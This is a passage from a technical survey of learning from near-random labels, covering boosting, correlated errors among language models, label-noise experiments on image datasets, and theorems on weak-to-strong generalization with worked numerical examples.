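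AdaBoost relies on a weak learner, an algorithm that can produce a new rule whenever the data change. After each rule, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples that the rule got wrong, and the weak learner finds another rule that beats chance on the reweighted data. If every rule has an edge of at least γ on its own weighting, a weighted vote of T rules misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the training examples. With an edge of 0.01, this bound falls below 5% after about 15,000 rules.

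Boosting requires the weak learner to find a rule with an edge over chance on every reweighting of the data, but the rules' errors don't have to be independent, as those of Condorcet's voters do. The edge requirement is strong. It is equivalent to assuming that some weighted vote of the available rules is right on every example by a clear margin. A fixed supervisor that is right on 51% of examples doesn't meet it, because its accuracy drops to zero when all the weight is on the other 49%. Boosting on the supervisor's labels instead of ground truth would only produce a closer copy of the supervisor.

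### How much language models' errors overlap

Language models are an obvious source of cheap labels, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Part of this overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but shared errors harm a majority vote whatever their cause.

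Kohli measured the effect on voting by running nine models, released in 2024 and 2025 by seven developers, on four tests. In three of them, the models judged logical relations between sentences, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models judged which of two responses was better.

| Test | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
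|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators' disagreement on each item explained only 7% of the gap between the actual and predicted accuracy. Taking one model from each developer didn't help, and having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Dawid and Skene's algorithm scored 70.7%, worse than simple voting.

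*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure. A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

If labelers were each right 51% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, combining even an unlimited number of them would give only 51.3% accuracy under the normal approximation. These tests don't establish that near-chance models would make such similar errors, because the models tested were far more accurate. Kim and colleagues found more overlap among more accurate models, even after accounting for developer and, where data were available, architecture and size. Weaker models may therefore make more varied mistakes. But human errors overlap too. Kohli estimated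 that ten annotators were worth between four and six independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. For 51% labelers to reach 95% accuracy by voting, the correlation would have to be hundreds of times lower.

### Which errors the student absorbs

Overlap between the supervisor and the student also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. The researchers scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, where 0 means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means their answers are identical.

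The more students resembled their supervisor on a task, the less they gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, still statistically significant. Students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after it. Their supervisors averaged 79.2%, so this was not a test of near-chance supervision.

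Students also learned things from their supervisors that training on correct labels didn't teach. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. If that trend continues, one model could gain less from another's labels.

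Li and Cai show that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among several supervisors, because a linear student filters out errors that it can't represent. The choice should depend on how much of each supervisor's error the student learns.

Suppose supervisor A has a squared error of 1, all of which the student absorbs. Supervisor B has a squared error of 9.25, of which the student absorbs 0.25, and the two supervisors' errors are uncorrelated. Giving A 90% of the weight minimizes the error of the combined labels, and a student trained on them absorbs an error of 0.82. Giving B 80% of the weight minimizes the error the student absorbs, which falls to 0.20. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the errors absorbed under these two ways of choosing weights can be arbitrarily large.

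Dawid and Skene's method of judging labelers by their agreement doesn't solve this problem. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not the error they share, which can change the best weights. A small set of correct labels can supply the missing information. With m supervisors, choosing the weights requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. These results apply to squared error and students that learn linearly from their labels, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one experiment, they ranked supervisors by accuracy and by their value to the student. The correlation between the rankings was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured.

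## Image classifiers trained on almost random labels

The best-known test of whether a neural network can learn from nearly random labels is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on data with up to 100 random labels for every reliable one.

### One reliable label in 101

The team took correctly labeled images and diluted them. For each correct label they added α random ones, attached to images from the same collection. Raising α therefore buried the correct labels without removing any. A random label is sometimes right by luck, so with K classes the true label appears with probability

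1/(1 + α) + α/(K(1 + α))

and each false label with probability α/(K(1 + α)). The table shows the heaviest dilution on each dataset.

| Images | Classes | α | True label | Each false label | Best network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 101-layer residual | 85% |
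| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 18-layer residual | 70% |

The ImageNet score counts an answer as right if the true category is among the network's top five guesses.

Only the MNIST labels are close to chance. The true digit is more common than each false one by just under one percentage point, and diluting the labels of a two-class task to the same degree would leave 50.5% of them correct. On ImageNet, the true label is about 200 times as common as any particular false one.

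Each MNIST image appeared about 101 times with conflicting labels, but a vote among those labels would pick the right digit only about 15% of the time, so the network had to combine evidence from different images of the same digit. Larger networks did this better. At α = 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy.

Rolnick and colleagues tested whether reusing images made the task easier, since no network can memorize several different labels for one picture. With 2,500 correctly labeled MNIST digits, the results were essentially identical whether they put the random labels on those same images or on other MNIST images.

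### How much data the dilution costs

The probability of the true label exceeds that of each false one by 1/(1 + α). By the 1/γ² law, the total number of labels needed should grow roughly as (1 + α)², and the number of correct labels among them roughly as 1 + α.

To reach 90% on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including random labels, the totals were about 22,000 and 510,000, a 23-fold increase, compared with the (51/11)², or about 21.5-fold, increase that the law predicts. The number of clean labels alone grew fivefold, compared with a predicted 4.6-fold. Across all their measurements, the team describes this growth as slightly faster than linear.

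The prediction agrees with the result a little better than it should, because it leaves out one effect. With ten classes, the random error in comparing two labels also shrinks as α rises, and accounting for this lowers the predicted 21.5 to about 17.5. The law therefore predicts the right scale but not the exact figure, and this test covers only one easy dataset.

Extrapolated to α = 100, the requirement is about 20,000 clean labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the 91% result is about what one would expect from the theory.

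The CIFAR-10 result also depended on having many labels. At α = 10, the network trained on 50,000 correct labels and 500,000 random ones. Standard benchmarks use labels of about the same quality but only 50,000 in total, and ordinary training does far worse on them.

### When the wrong labels favor one class

Real supervisors rarely spread their errors evenly. In a second experiment on MNIST, with α fixed at 20, the team made some false labels more common than others. A parameter δ set the imbalance, from δ = 0, where all false labels were equally common, to δ = 1, where the most common false label was as frequent as the true one. The most common false label was the digit most easily confused with the true one, the digit least easily confused with it, or a digit chosen at random.

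Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ approached 1. This fits the rule that the true label must be the most common one. By the 1/γ² law, a smaller lead for the true label should only raise the number of labels needed. The network needed roughly 4,000 clean labels at this dilution, and MNIST provided 60,000, enough to learn from a lead about a quarter as large.

The errors in this experiment depended on the digit but never on the particular image. The experiment doesn't cover supervisors whose errors do depend on the image, such as one that always misreads sevens with a crossbar.

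The drop in accuracy also depended on which images carried the random labels. Diluting CIFAR-10 with randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, lowered accuracy only about half as much. Diluting it with randomly labeled static didn't lower accuracy at all.

### Why networks learn the pattern before the noise

These results were surprising because Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that standard large networks can memorize a training set whose labels are entirely random. A network that memorized a near-chance supervisor's labels from the start would learn nothing from them.

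Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn simple shared patterns first. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random initializations. With real data, the network consistently classified many examples correctly and many others incorrectly, which suggests that some examples fit an easily learned pattern. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Adding examples also lengthened training far more when the data contained noise, since the network has to fit each noisy example separately.

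This happens because gradients add up across training examples. Each example pushes the network's parameters toward its own label, and all examples push about equally hard at the start because the network gives every class about the same probability. If a million examples with 51% accurate labels share a useful feature, about 510,000 push the network to use the feature correctly and 490,000 push the other way. The net push is 20,000, against random variation of about 1,000. With only 1,000 examples, the net push is 20 and the random variation is about 32. When labels are barely better than chance, the network therefore learns the pattern first only if it has enough of them.

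Rolnick and colleagues saw the same cancellation in their experiments. Networks update on small batches of examples, and larger batches made training more robust to noise. The team also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss. Accuracy then didn't fall as α increased, because the noise shrank the average gradient without changing its direction.

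Memorization takes over once the network has learned the pattern. Each example pushes the network with a strength equal to the difference between its label and the network's prediction. If the network gives the true class a probability of 90%, that strength is only 0.1 for a correctly labeled example but at least 0.9 for a mislabeled one. The mislabeled examples come to dominate, and the network fits them using details peculiar to each image.

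Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points. The result holds for any label accuracy above chance, provided the clusters are tight enough and the dataset is large. It also requires many features, between 0.51 and 1 per example when 51% of the labels are accurate, because a linear classifier with far fewer can't memorize random labels.

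*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes the related result that deep networks without nonlinearities learn the strongest correlations between inputs and labels first. Dilution weakens the true pattern's correlation, so with too little data the accidental correlations can be stronger, and the network would learn those first instead.

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) measured how much test accuracy a standard network loses by memorizing random labels, training it on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data. With half the labels replaced by random ones, test accuracy peaked at 79.4% and then fell to 57.9%. With 90% replaced, it peaked at 42.7% and ended at 16.8%. Stopping at the peak would avoid the loss, but finding the peak requires some correct labels.

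### What "90% noise" means

Most later work uses CIFAR-10 with "symmetric" noise, a term with two meanings. Li, Socher and Hoi replace 90% of the labels with random draws from all ten classes, including the true one. One replacement in ten is correct by chance, so 19% of the labels are correct and each of the nine wrong classes gets 9%. This is the same label quality as α = 9 in the dilution experiments.

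Other researchers draw replacements only from the nine wrong classes. At 90% noise, all ten labels are then equally common and the supervisor is useless. At 80% noise, 20% of labels are correct, which is nearly the same as at 90% noise under the first convention. DivideMix, the method introduced in the 2020 paper, scores similarly on the two, at 79.8% and 76.0% respectively.

DivideMix takes advantage of the period before memorization, when the network fits correct labels better than wrong ones:

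1. Train two networks briefly on all the labels.
2. Measure how badly each network fits each label, and sort the labels into a well-fitted group and a poorly fitted one.
3. Keep the labels in the well-fitted group, but blend each with the network's own prediction if it looks doubtful.
4. Discard the other labels and replace them with the two networks' average guess.
5. Train on the result, then sort the labels again and repeat.

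Each network trains on data sorted by the other. If a network sorted its own data, a wrong label it had already memorized would look well fitted, and further training would reinforce the mistake.

A successor, *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds information that doesn't come from the labels. It uses DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels, to find the ten images most similar to each picture. When a picture's label looks reliable, XMix also accepts any matching labels among its neighbors. The table compares the methods under the first convention.

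| Labels replaced | Labels correct | Each false label | Ordinary training, peak | DivideMix (2020) | XMix (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5% | 79.4% | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 28% | 8% | 62.9% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| 90% | 19% | 9% | 42.7% | 76.0% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 9.5% | – | 51.3% | 92.7% |
| 98% | 11.8% | 9.8% | – | 17.2% | 56.5% |

XMix succeeds at 90% noise even though only about a third of the labels it selects are correct. It keeps 96% of the correct labels, and the next stage of training works despite the incorrect ones it also keeps.

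The drop at 98% is probably due more to the method than to a lack of information in the labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If a student could already sort them perfectly into ten unnamed groups, about 590 images in each group would have the true label and about 490 would have each of the nine false labels. That difference of 100 is three standard deviations, so the labels would usually be enough to name the groups correctly.

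Methods that change only the loss function have achieved less. The best one in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reached 83.2% at 60% noise, well below DivideMix's score at 80% noise. Another approach, in *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026), uses a small set of correct labels to estimate separately how much to trust each given label and how much to trust the network's own guess.

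### Human mistakes are harder to ignore

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, 2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training images, to test whether these methods work on real mistakes. Three people labeled each CIFAR-10 image. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and majority votes about 9%. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, includes a "worst" set that uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three people gave one, so 40% of its labels are wrong.

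The workers' errors depended on the image. The team grouped similar pictures within each class and found that workers mislabeled different groups in different ways, far more than chance would explain. They then made artificial labels that had the same overall confusion between classes but did not depend on the image. On the worst set, a network with ordinary training was 9 points less accurate with the human labels than with the artificial ones, while DivideMix lost only 0.3 points. The ordinary network also memorized the human errors more readily, presumably because people make similar mistakes on similar pictures.

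In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), one small network scored about the same when trained on human labels that were 40% wrong (81.6%) as when trained on labels with 50% symmetric noise (81.8%).

For CIFAR-100, where workers chose among 100 categories, the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so collecting more such labels wouldn't help. Some of the "errors" were arguably correct, though. Workers often labeled a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man", while the official label was "flatfish".

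### A linear classifier on features learned without labels

Zhu and colleagues, whose theory favored ignoring the noise, tried a much simpler method than DivideMix. They computed features for each image with DINOv2, left that model unchanged, and fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels without correcting for the noise.

| Human labels | Share wrong | DivideMix | ProMix (2023) | Linear classifier on DINOv2 (2024) | XMix (2026) |
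|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority | 9% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 71.1% | 73.8% | 83.2% | 74.2% |

Changing the linear classifier's loss function raised its score on the worst set to 96.7%, slightly above XMix's. *XMix* doesn't compare its method with the linear classifier, which is still 9 points ahead of XMix on CIFAR-100. Both methods rely on DINOv2, but XMix uses it only to find similar images and trains a smaller network from scratch. Much of the linear classifier's advantage therefore comes from better features, so its score is a poor measure of how much it learned from the labels.

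Its results with random errors come closer to chance. When replacement labels were drawn only from the wrong classes, the linear classifier scored 99.3% with no noise, 95.5% with 80% of labels wrong and 76.9% with 85% wrong. At 90%, where the labels carry no information, it scored 10.1%. At 95%, the true label was the rarest of the ten, so the classifier learned to avoid it and accuracy fell to 0.9%.

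Features from a weaker network, also pretrained without labels, gave 83.9% at the 85% noise rate, more than DINOv2's features did. XMix scored 92.7% with labels of about the same quality, so good features alone aren't enough to extract all the information in near-chance labels.

The linear classifier resists memorization partly because it has at most a few thousand features and 50,000 training examples. That protection weakens with less data. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) studies the problem with 5,000 images and up to 1,280 features.

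Leaving the pretrained model unchanged also protects its features. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) reports that in several networks trained on noisy labels, the deep layers came to group mislabeled images with the wrong class. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of DINOv2 after fitting the linear classifier. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 98.2% with correct labels, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst human labels.

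## Theorems on students taught by a nearly random model

A trained model's errors follow a rule, unlike random flips, and a more capable student may be able to learn that rule exactly. Several theorems describe when the student learns the truth instead, mostly for simple models in which training changes only a final linear layer.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove the most extreme result, that a student's accuracy can approach 100% while its supervisor's approaches 50%. This can happen even though the student could represent the supervisor perfectly and fits every label it receives, including the wrong ones.

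### A few favored directions

In Wu and Sahai's setup, the supervisor learns a yes-or-no task from n correctly labeled examples, then labels m new inputs for the student, where m is larger than n. Both models are linear classifiers on fixed features, such as the numbers a pretrained network computes for each input. The features follow a bell curve, and both models have far more features than training examples.

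The student's features vary much more along a few directions, which Wu and Sahai call favored, than along the rest. A direction is a weighted combination of features. The correct answer is the sign of the input's position along one favored direction, but neither model is given which one. The supervisor has a subset of the student's directions, including the one that determines the answer, and its favored directions vary more than the rest by a smaller margin.

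Three exponents, p, q and r, describe the student. It has n^p features and n^r favored directions, and the favored directions together account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. The variance along a favored direction is then about n^(p−q−r) times the variance along an ordinary one. The supervisor has its own p, q and r.

The worked example below uses p = 3, q = 1.1 and r = 0.5 for the student, and p = 2.5, q = 1.4 and r = 0.5 for the supervisor. When n = 10,000, the student has a trillion features and 100 favored directions, each with about 400,000 times the variance of an ordinary one. The supervisor has 10 billion features and 100 favored directions, each with about 250 times the ordinary variance.

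### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

With more features than examples, infinitely many linear classifiers fit the training labels exactly. Wu and Sahai's models use the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent approaches if it starts from zero. This choice favors high-variance directions, because a small weight there changes the predictions as much as a large weight elsewhere.

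When features vastly outnumber examples, the weight this solution puts on each direction is roughly proportional to a sum over all m training examples of the input's position along that direction times its label. For the true direction, the sum grows in proportion to m times the supervisor's edge. For a direction unrelated to the labels, the sum is random and its size grows only like √m.

The student's score for a new input is therefore a multiple of the input's position along the true direction, plus a mixture of everything else. Wu and Sahai call the size of the first part survival and the size of the second contamination. If λ is survival divided by contamination,

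accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A λ of 0 gives 50% accuracy, a λ of 1 gives 75%, and a λ of 10 gives 97%. An accuracy of 51% corresponds to a λ of about 0.03.

Memorizing wrong labels damaged the image networks described earlier, but it does little harm here, an effect statisticians call benign overfitting. The student memorizes each label by spreading tiny weights over a huge number of ordinary directions. These weights add up to that label on its training example and largely cancel on new inputs.

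### The theorem and a worked case

Write the number of weak labels as m = n^u, and define for each model

τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r)

The supervisor's accuracy tends to 50% as n grows if its τ is negative. According to the theorem as stated, the student's accuracy tends to 100% if

u > (q + r of the supervisor) − min(1 − r, τ of the student)

and to 50% if u is below that threshold. The theorem also has two upper limits on u and a condition on the supervisor's q + r. The worked example meets all of them for some values of u:

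| Condition | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's τ is below 0 | 2.5 + 1 − 2 × 1.9 = −0.3 |
| Supervisor's q + r is above 1 | 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 |
| Enough weak labels | u > 1.9 − min(0.5, 0.8) = 1.4 |
| u is below the student's q + r | u < 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6 |
| Technical upper limit on u | u < (3 + 1 + 1.6 − 1.9)/2 = 1.85 |

The exponents also meet the requirement that q be below p − r for each model (1.1 < 2.5 and 1.4 < 2), and the supervisor's directions fit inside the student's. The theorem therefore guarantees success in the limit when u is between 1.4 and 1.6. For n = 10,000, that range corresponds to about 400,000 to 2.5 million weak labels, although the guarantee doesn't cover any particular n.

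The lower threshold also follows the 1/γ² law. The student has to pick out the true direction from n^0.5 favored ones, which takes on the order of n^0.5/γ² labels. In the proof, the correlation between the supervisor's score and the true direction is about n^(−0.45). The edge γ is proportional to that correlation, so the student needs about n^0.5 × n^0.9 = n^1.4 labels.

That threshold may be too high. The proof computes the correlation from the supervisor's weights alone, but a score depends on the weights multiplied by the feature values, which are larger along favored directions. Allowing for this raises the correlation to about n^(−0.15) and lowers the requirement to about n^0.8 labels, which any m above n would meet. In this example, the student would still succeed between 1.4 and 1.6 but would no longer be predicted to fail below 1.4. With a supervisor closer to chance, the student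 would still fail in some range.

Below the upper limit of 1.6, principal component analysis, the standard method for finding high-variance directions, can't locate the favored directions from the inputs alone. Wu and Sahai don't show that the student fails above this limit, but they expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the labels far outnumber its features, which would take more than n³ labels here.

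"Nearly random" is also a statement about very large n. Ignoring constant factors, the supervisor's λ in this example is about n^(−0.15). With 10,000 correct labels its accuracy would be about 58%, and it would take about 10 billion to bring it down to 51%. (The supervisor gets worse as n grows because the model gives it n^2.5 features, so the true direction becomes harder to find.)

Wu and Sahai ran simulations with n = 50 and between 50 and about 160 weak labels, using other exponents. The supervisor was close to guessing, and the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels, without a sudden jump from 50% to 100%. A classifier that averaged the examples of each class did much better than one that fitted every label exactly. The averaging classifier resembles the early steps of gradient descent, so this result supports stopping training early.

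In the worked example, the student would also succeed if it trained directly on the supervisor's n correct labels, so the supervisor is useful only if the student can't get those labels. For other exponents, the student fails when trained on the n correct labels but succeeds when trained on a larger number of weak ones. But a model can't improve itself this way, because when supervisor and student have identical features, the conditions for the supervisor to fail and the student to succeed contradict each other.

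The same thresholds apply when an input can belong to several classes and the supervisor gives a yes-or-no label for each class. Wu and Sahai argue that many such labels can even teach a student to pick the single best class when the same number of correct labels that each name one class would fail. With many classes, a label that names one class gives little information about the others.

### What the favored direction contributes

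The student succeeds because its features already emphasize the true direction. In the worked example, this narrows the search from n³ directions to n^0.5 before the student sees any labels. A supervisor that never changes its answer can't reveal its errors, so the student's features have to determine which part of the labels it learns.

If the truth depended equally on a favored direction and an ordinary one, the student would learn only the favored part, and its accuracy would level off at 75%. If the truth lay entirely along ordinary directions, the favored ones would overwhelm it. Wu and Sahai argue that a jump to 100% requires the truth to line up almost exactly with a favored direction. They expect this to be rare in practice, so they expect more labels to move the student from one intermediate level of accuracy to another.

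The assumption about the supervisor's errors matters just as much. Most of what the supervisor learns lies along directions that are ordinary for both models, so the student's fit suppresses them. If the supervisor instead marked long statements as true, and length were one of the student's favored directions, the same fitting rule would amplify the mistake. Wu and Sahai expect, but don't prove, that even a moderate emphasis on the supervisor's mistaken direction would lead the student to imitate it, given enough labels.

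### When more labels teach the supervisor's errors

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student whose features are no better than its supervisor's. Both predict numbers instead of classes and are scored by average squared error. The supervisor fits n noisy measurements exactly, using the smallest possible weights. The student then fits the supervisor's predictions on m new inputs in the same way.

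The student recovers only the part of the supervisor's weights that its m training inputs determine. If it has at least as many inputs as features, it recovers all the weights and becomes an exact copy. With fewer inputs, it loses some of the supervisor's signal and error, and tends to keep more of both along high-variance directions. The student improves on its supervisor when it loses more error than signal.

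In one simulation, the models had 400 features and the supervisor trained on 200 examples. The student was worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, but its advantage fell toward zero as the number of labels approached 400. When the measurements were noisier and the variances declined more steeply from one feature to the next, the student was better with one or two labels, worse with roughly 3 to 29, and better again with more.

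A student with more features than its supervisor can behave differently. In another of Zeinalpour and Najafi's examples, 20 of 400 input coordinates carry the signal, the supervisor has 16 randomly chosen features, and the student has 320. Their formulas predict that the student will beat its supervisor with about 45 to 143 labels, do worse with about 143 to 649, and beat it again with any larger number. The student's error becomes extremely large near 320 labels, where it has as many labels as features.

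Above 649 labels, more labels only help, because the student's 320 features are too few to reproduce everything the supervisor does across 400 coordinates. The student needs a limit on either labels or features that can stop it from copying the supervisor exactly. With more than 400 of both, it would copy the supervisor exactly.

These results are compatible with Wu and Sahai's theorem. In the worked example, the student has n³ features and at most n^1.6 labels, which is far too few labels to copy its supervisor. The two papers conflict only if one takes "more weak labels help" as a general rule.

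### How far a student can improve in squared error

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show that a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining, but they also prove a limit on its gain. Both models have one hidden layer of random units, and training changes only how the network combines them. The student has many more units than the supervisor. The supervisor is the best possible network of its size, so its errors come only from having too few units.

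Measure loss as squared error, on a scale where always guessing zero has a loss of 1. Medvedev and colleagues prove that

student's loss ≥ 3/4 × (supervisor's loss)²

A supervisor with a loss of 0.1 could therefore have a student with a loss as low as 0.0075, but no lower. They also show that if the supervisor's loss is close to that of a constant guess, the student's must be too. So, measured by squared error, this kind of student can't be accurate if its supervisor is only slightly better than chance.

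This is because the student starts at zero and gradually learns each component of the supervisor's function, approaching the supervisor's level without exceeding it. When the best small network explains almost none of the target, its predictions are close to zero everywhere. The student's predictions are no larger overall, so they can't come close to the target.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026), a sequel, sharpens the limit. Using formulas that approximate the losses of large networks, it finds that the student's loss is at least the square of the supervisor's. So if the supervisor explains a small share ε of the target's variance, the student can explain at most about 2ε.

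Suppose the supervisor's scores and the target are jointly normal, and the supervisor gets the sign right 51% of the time. The correlation between the scores and the target is then about 0.03, so the supervisor explains about 0.1% of the variance. The supervisor's loss is 0.999, and its student's loss can't fall below 0.998.

But a student can classify accurately even when its squared error is close to that of a constant guess. Suppose the correct answers are +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A student that outputs +0.01 for every "yes" and −0.01 for every "no" has a squared error of 0.98, yet the sign of its output is always right. The scores of Wu and Sahai's successful student likewise shrink toward zero as n grows, while their signs become more reliable. Their theorem can therefore guarantee nearly 100% accuracy where the quadratic limit allows almost no reduction in squared error.

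Oliveira and Paquette show that the student can reach the limit if training stops at the right time. Their result covers targets that are simple polynomials of a single degree, and it requires the supervisor to have enough units to learn them. Training for too long removes the gain because the student eventually copies the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor has too few units to learn the target at all, both losses stay at a fixed level no matter when training stops.

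The gain can also be small when the supervisor's overall loss is low. In one of their examples, inputs have d coordinates and the supervisor has d³ units. The target is mostly a degree-two pattern, but a degree-four pattern accounts for a share of its variance proportional to 1/d. The supervisor learns only the degree-two pattern. Its loss is on the order of 1/d, and the best possible student improves on that by only a constant factor. The student can remove errors caused by the supervisor's particular random units, but it can't supply a pattern that the supervisor never learned. These results assume that the approximate formulas carry over to real networks, and the team's simulations agree closely with them.

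Medvedev and colleagues' limit doesn't cover a student whose final layer starts from a pretrained state, because such a student already has its own predictions and isn't restricted to a weakened version of its supervisor's. The limit therefore doesn't cover the large language models for which Burns and colleagues designed their experiment.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), relate the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. They call the average squared difference between the two models' predictions the misfit. Suppose the student has unlimited weak labels and picks the closest match to them from a set of rules that includes the truth. If the set is also convex, meaning that averaging any two of its rules gives another rule in the set, then

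student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

All three quantities are squared distances. The result is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, and it becomes an exact equality if the student can also scale and add its rules freely. Measuring the misfit requires no correct labels, so the misfit looks like a way to estimate improvement when nobody knows the answers.

When the supervisor is near chance, that estimate is a poor guide to what the student has learned. The table shows the equality for supervisors that answer +1 or −1. In the "random" rows, the student can't represent the supervisor's errors, so its best fit is the truth multiplied by 1 − 2η, where η is the noise rate.

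| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, random errors | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 100% |
| 51% accurate, random errors | 1.96 | 0.9996 | 0.9604 | 100% |
| Pure guesser | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 51% accurate, errors the student can represent | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 | 51% |

The pure guesser produces the largest gain in the table, although its student learns nothing and always outputs zero. Always outputting zero has a squared error one point lower than guessing at random with full confidence. The 51% supervisor produces a slightly smaller gain, but its student is always right. The misfits in the two cases differ by only (1 − 2η)² = 0.0004. A large misfit therefore shows that the student rejected most of the supervisor's labels, but when the supervisor is near chance, it barely indicates whether the student learned the truth.

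Disagreement on the training labels can be even more misleading. Wu and Sahai's student fits all of these labels exactly, so its misfit on them is zero, but it disagrees with its supervisor on almost half of new inputs.

### Mistakes with correctly labeled neighbors

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan argue that a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when fitting them would cause errors elsewhere. Their argument requires a condition called expansion, and it assumes that the student usually gives the same answer to neighboring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same statement. Expansion means that any sizable group of mislabeled inputs has enough neighbors among the correctly labeled ones. A student that repeats the mistakes must therefore also contradict correct labels on those neighbors.

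For two classes and a student that always gives neighbors the same label, a simple version of the condition is enough to make the true labels the best fit to the supervisor's labels. It requires every group of mislabeled inputs to have more correctly labeled neighbors than members. A student that copied the group's wrong labels would also get those neighbors wrong, so it would lose more agreement with the supervisor than it gained.

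This condition becomes very demanding near chance. If the supervisor is 90% accurate, its mistakes make up 10% of the data, and just over 11% of the correctly labeled inputs must have a mislabeled neighbor. At 51% accuracy, mistakes make up 49% of the data, and that share rises to more than 96%. Smaller groups of mistakes must meet the same standard, so correct labels have to outnumber wrong ones by a very small margin almost everywhere.

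Random errors can satisfy this condition if each neighborhood is large. Suppose the inputs form separate clusters, and all members of a cluster are neighbors. The condition then holds in any cluster where most labels are correct. If each label is independently correct with probability 51%, this happens in only 58% of clusters with 101 members, but in 98% of clusters with 10,001. The condition is therefore much more likely to hold for a student that recognizes broad categories than for one that recognizes only close paraphrases.

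When errors follow a pattern, large clusters don't help. The consistent labeler judges statements by their length, so if neighboring statements have similar lengths, most of its mistakes will have other mistakes as neighbors. The student can then repeat those mistakes while contradicting few correct labels. Defining neighbors differently, for example as long and short versions of the same claim, could restore expansion, but only if the student already treats the two versions as equivalent. Checking whether expansion holds for a particular supervisor requires some correct labels to identify its mistakes.

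## Language-model experiments with the smallest supervisors

Most of the theorems above don't cover large pretrained students, so the evidence about these students comes mainly from experiments. Burns and colleagues ran the first large set in 2023, using base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students of the smallest supervisors improved noticeably on language tasks but hardly at all at chess.

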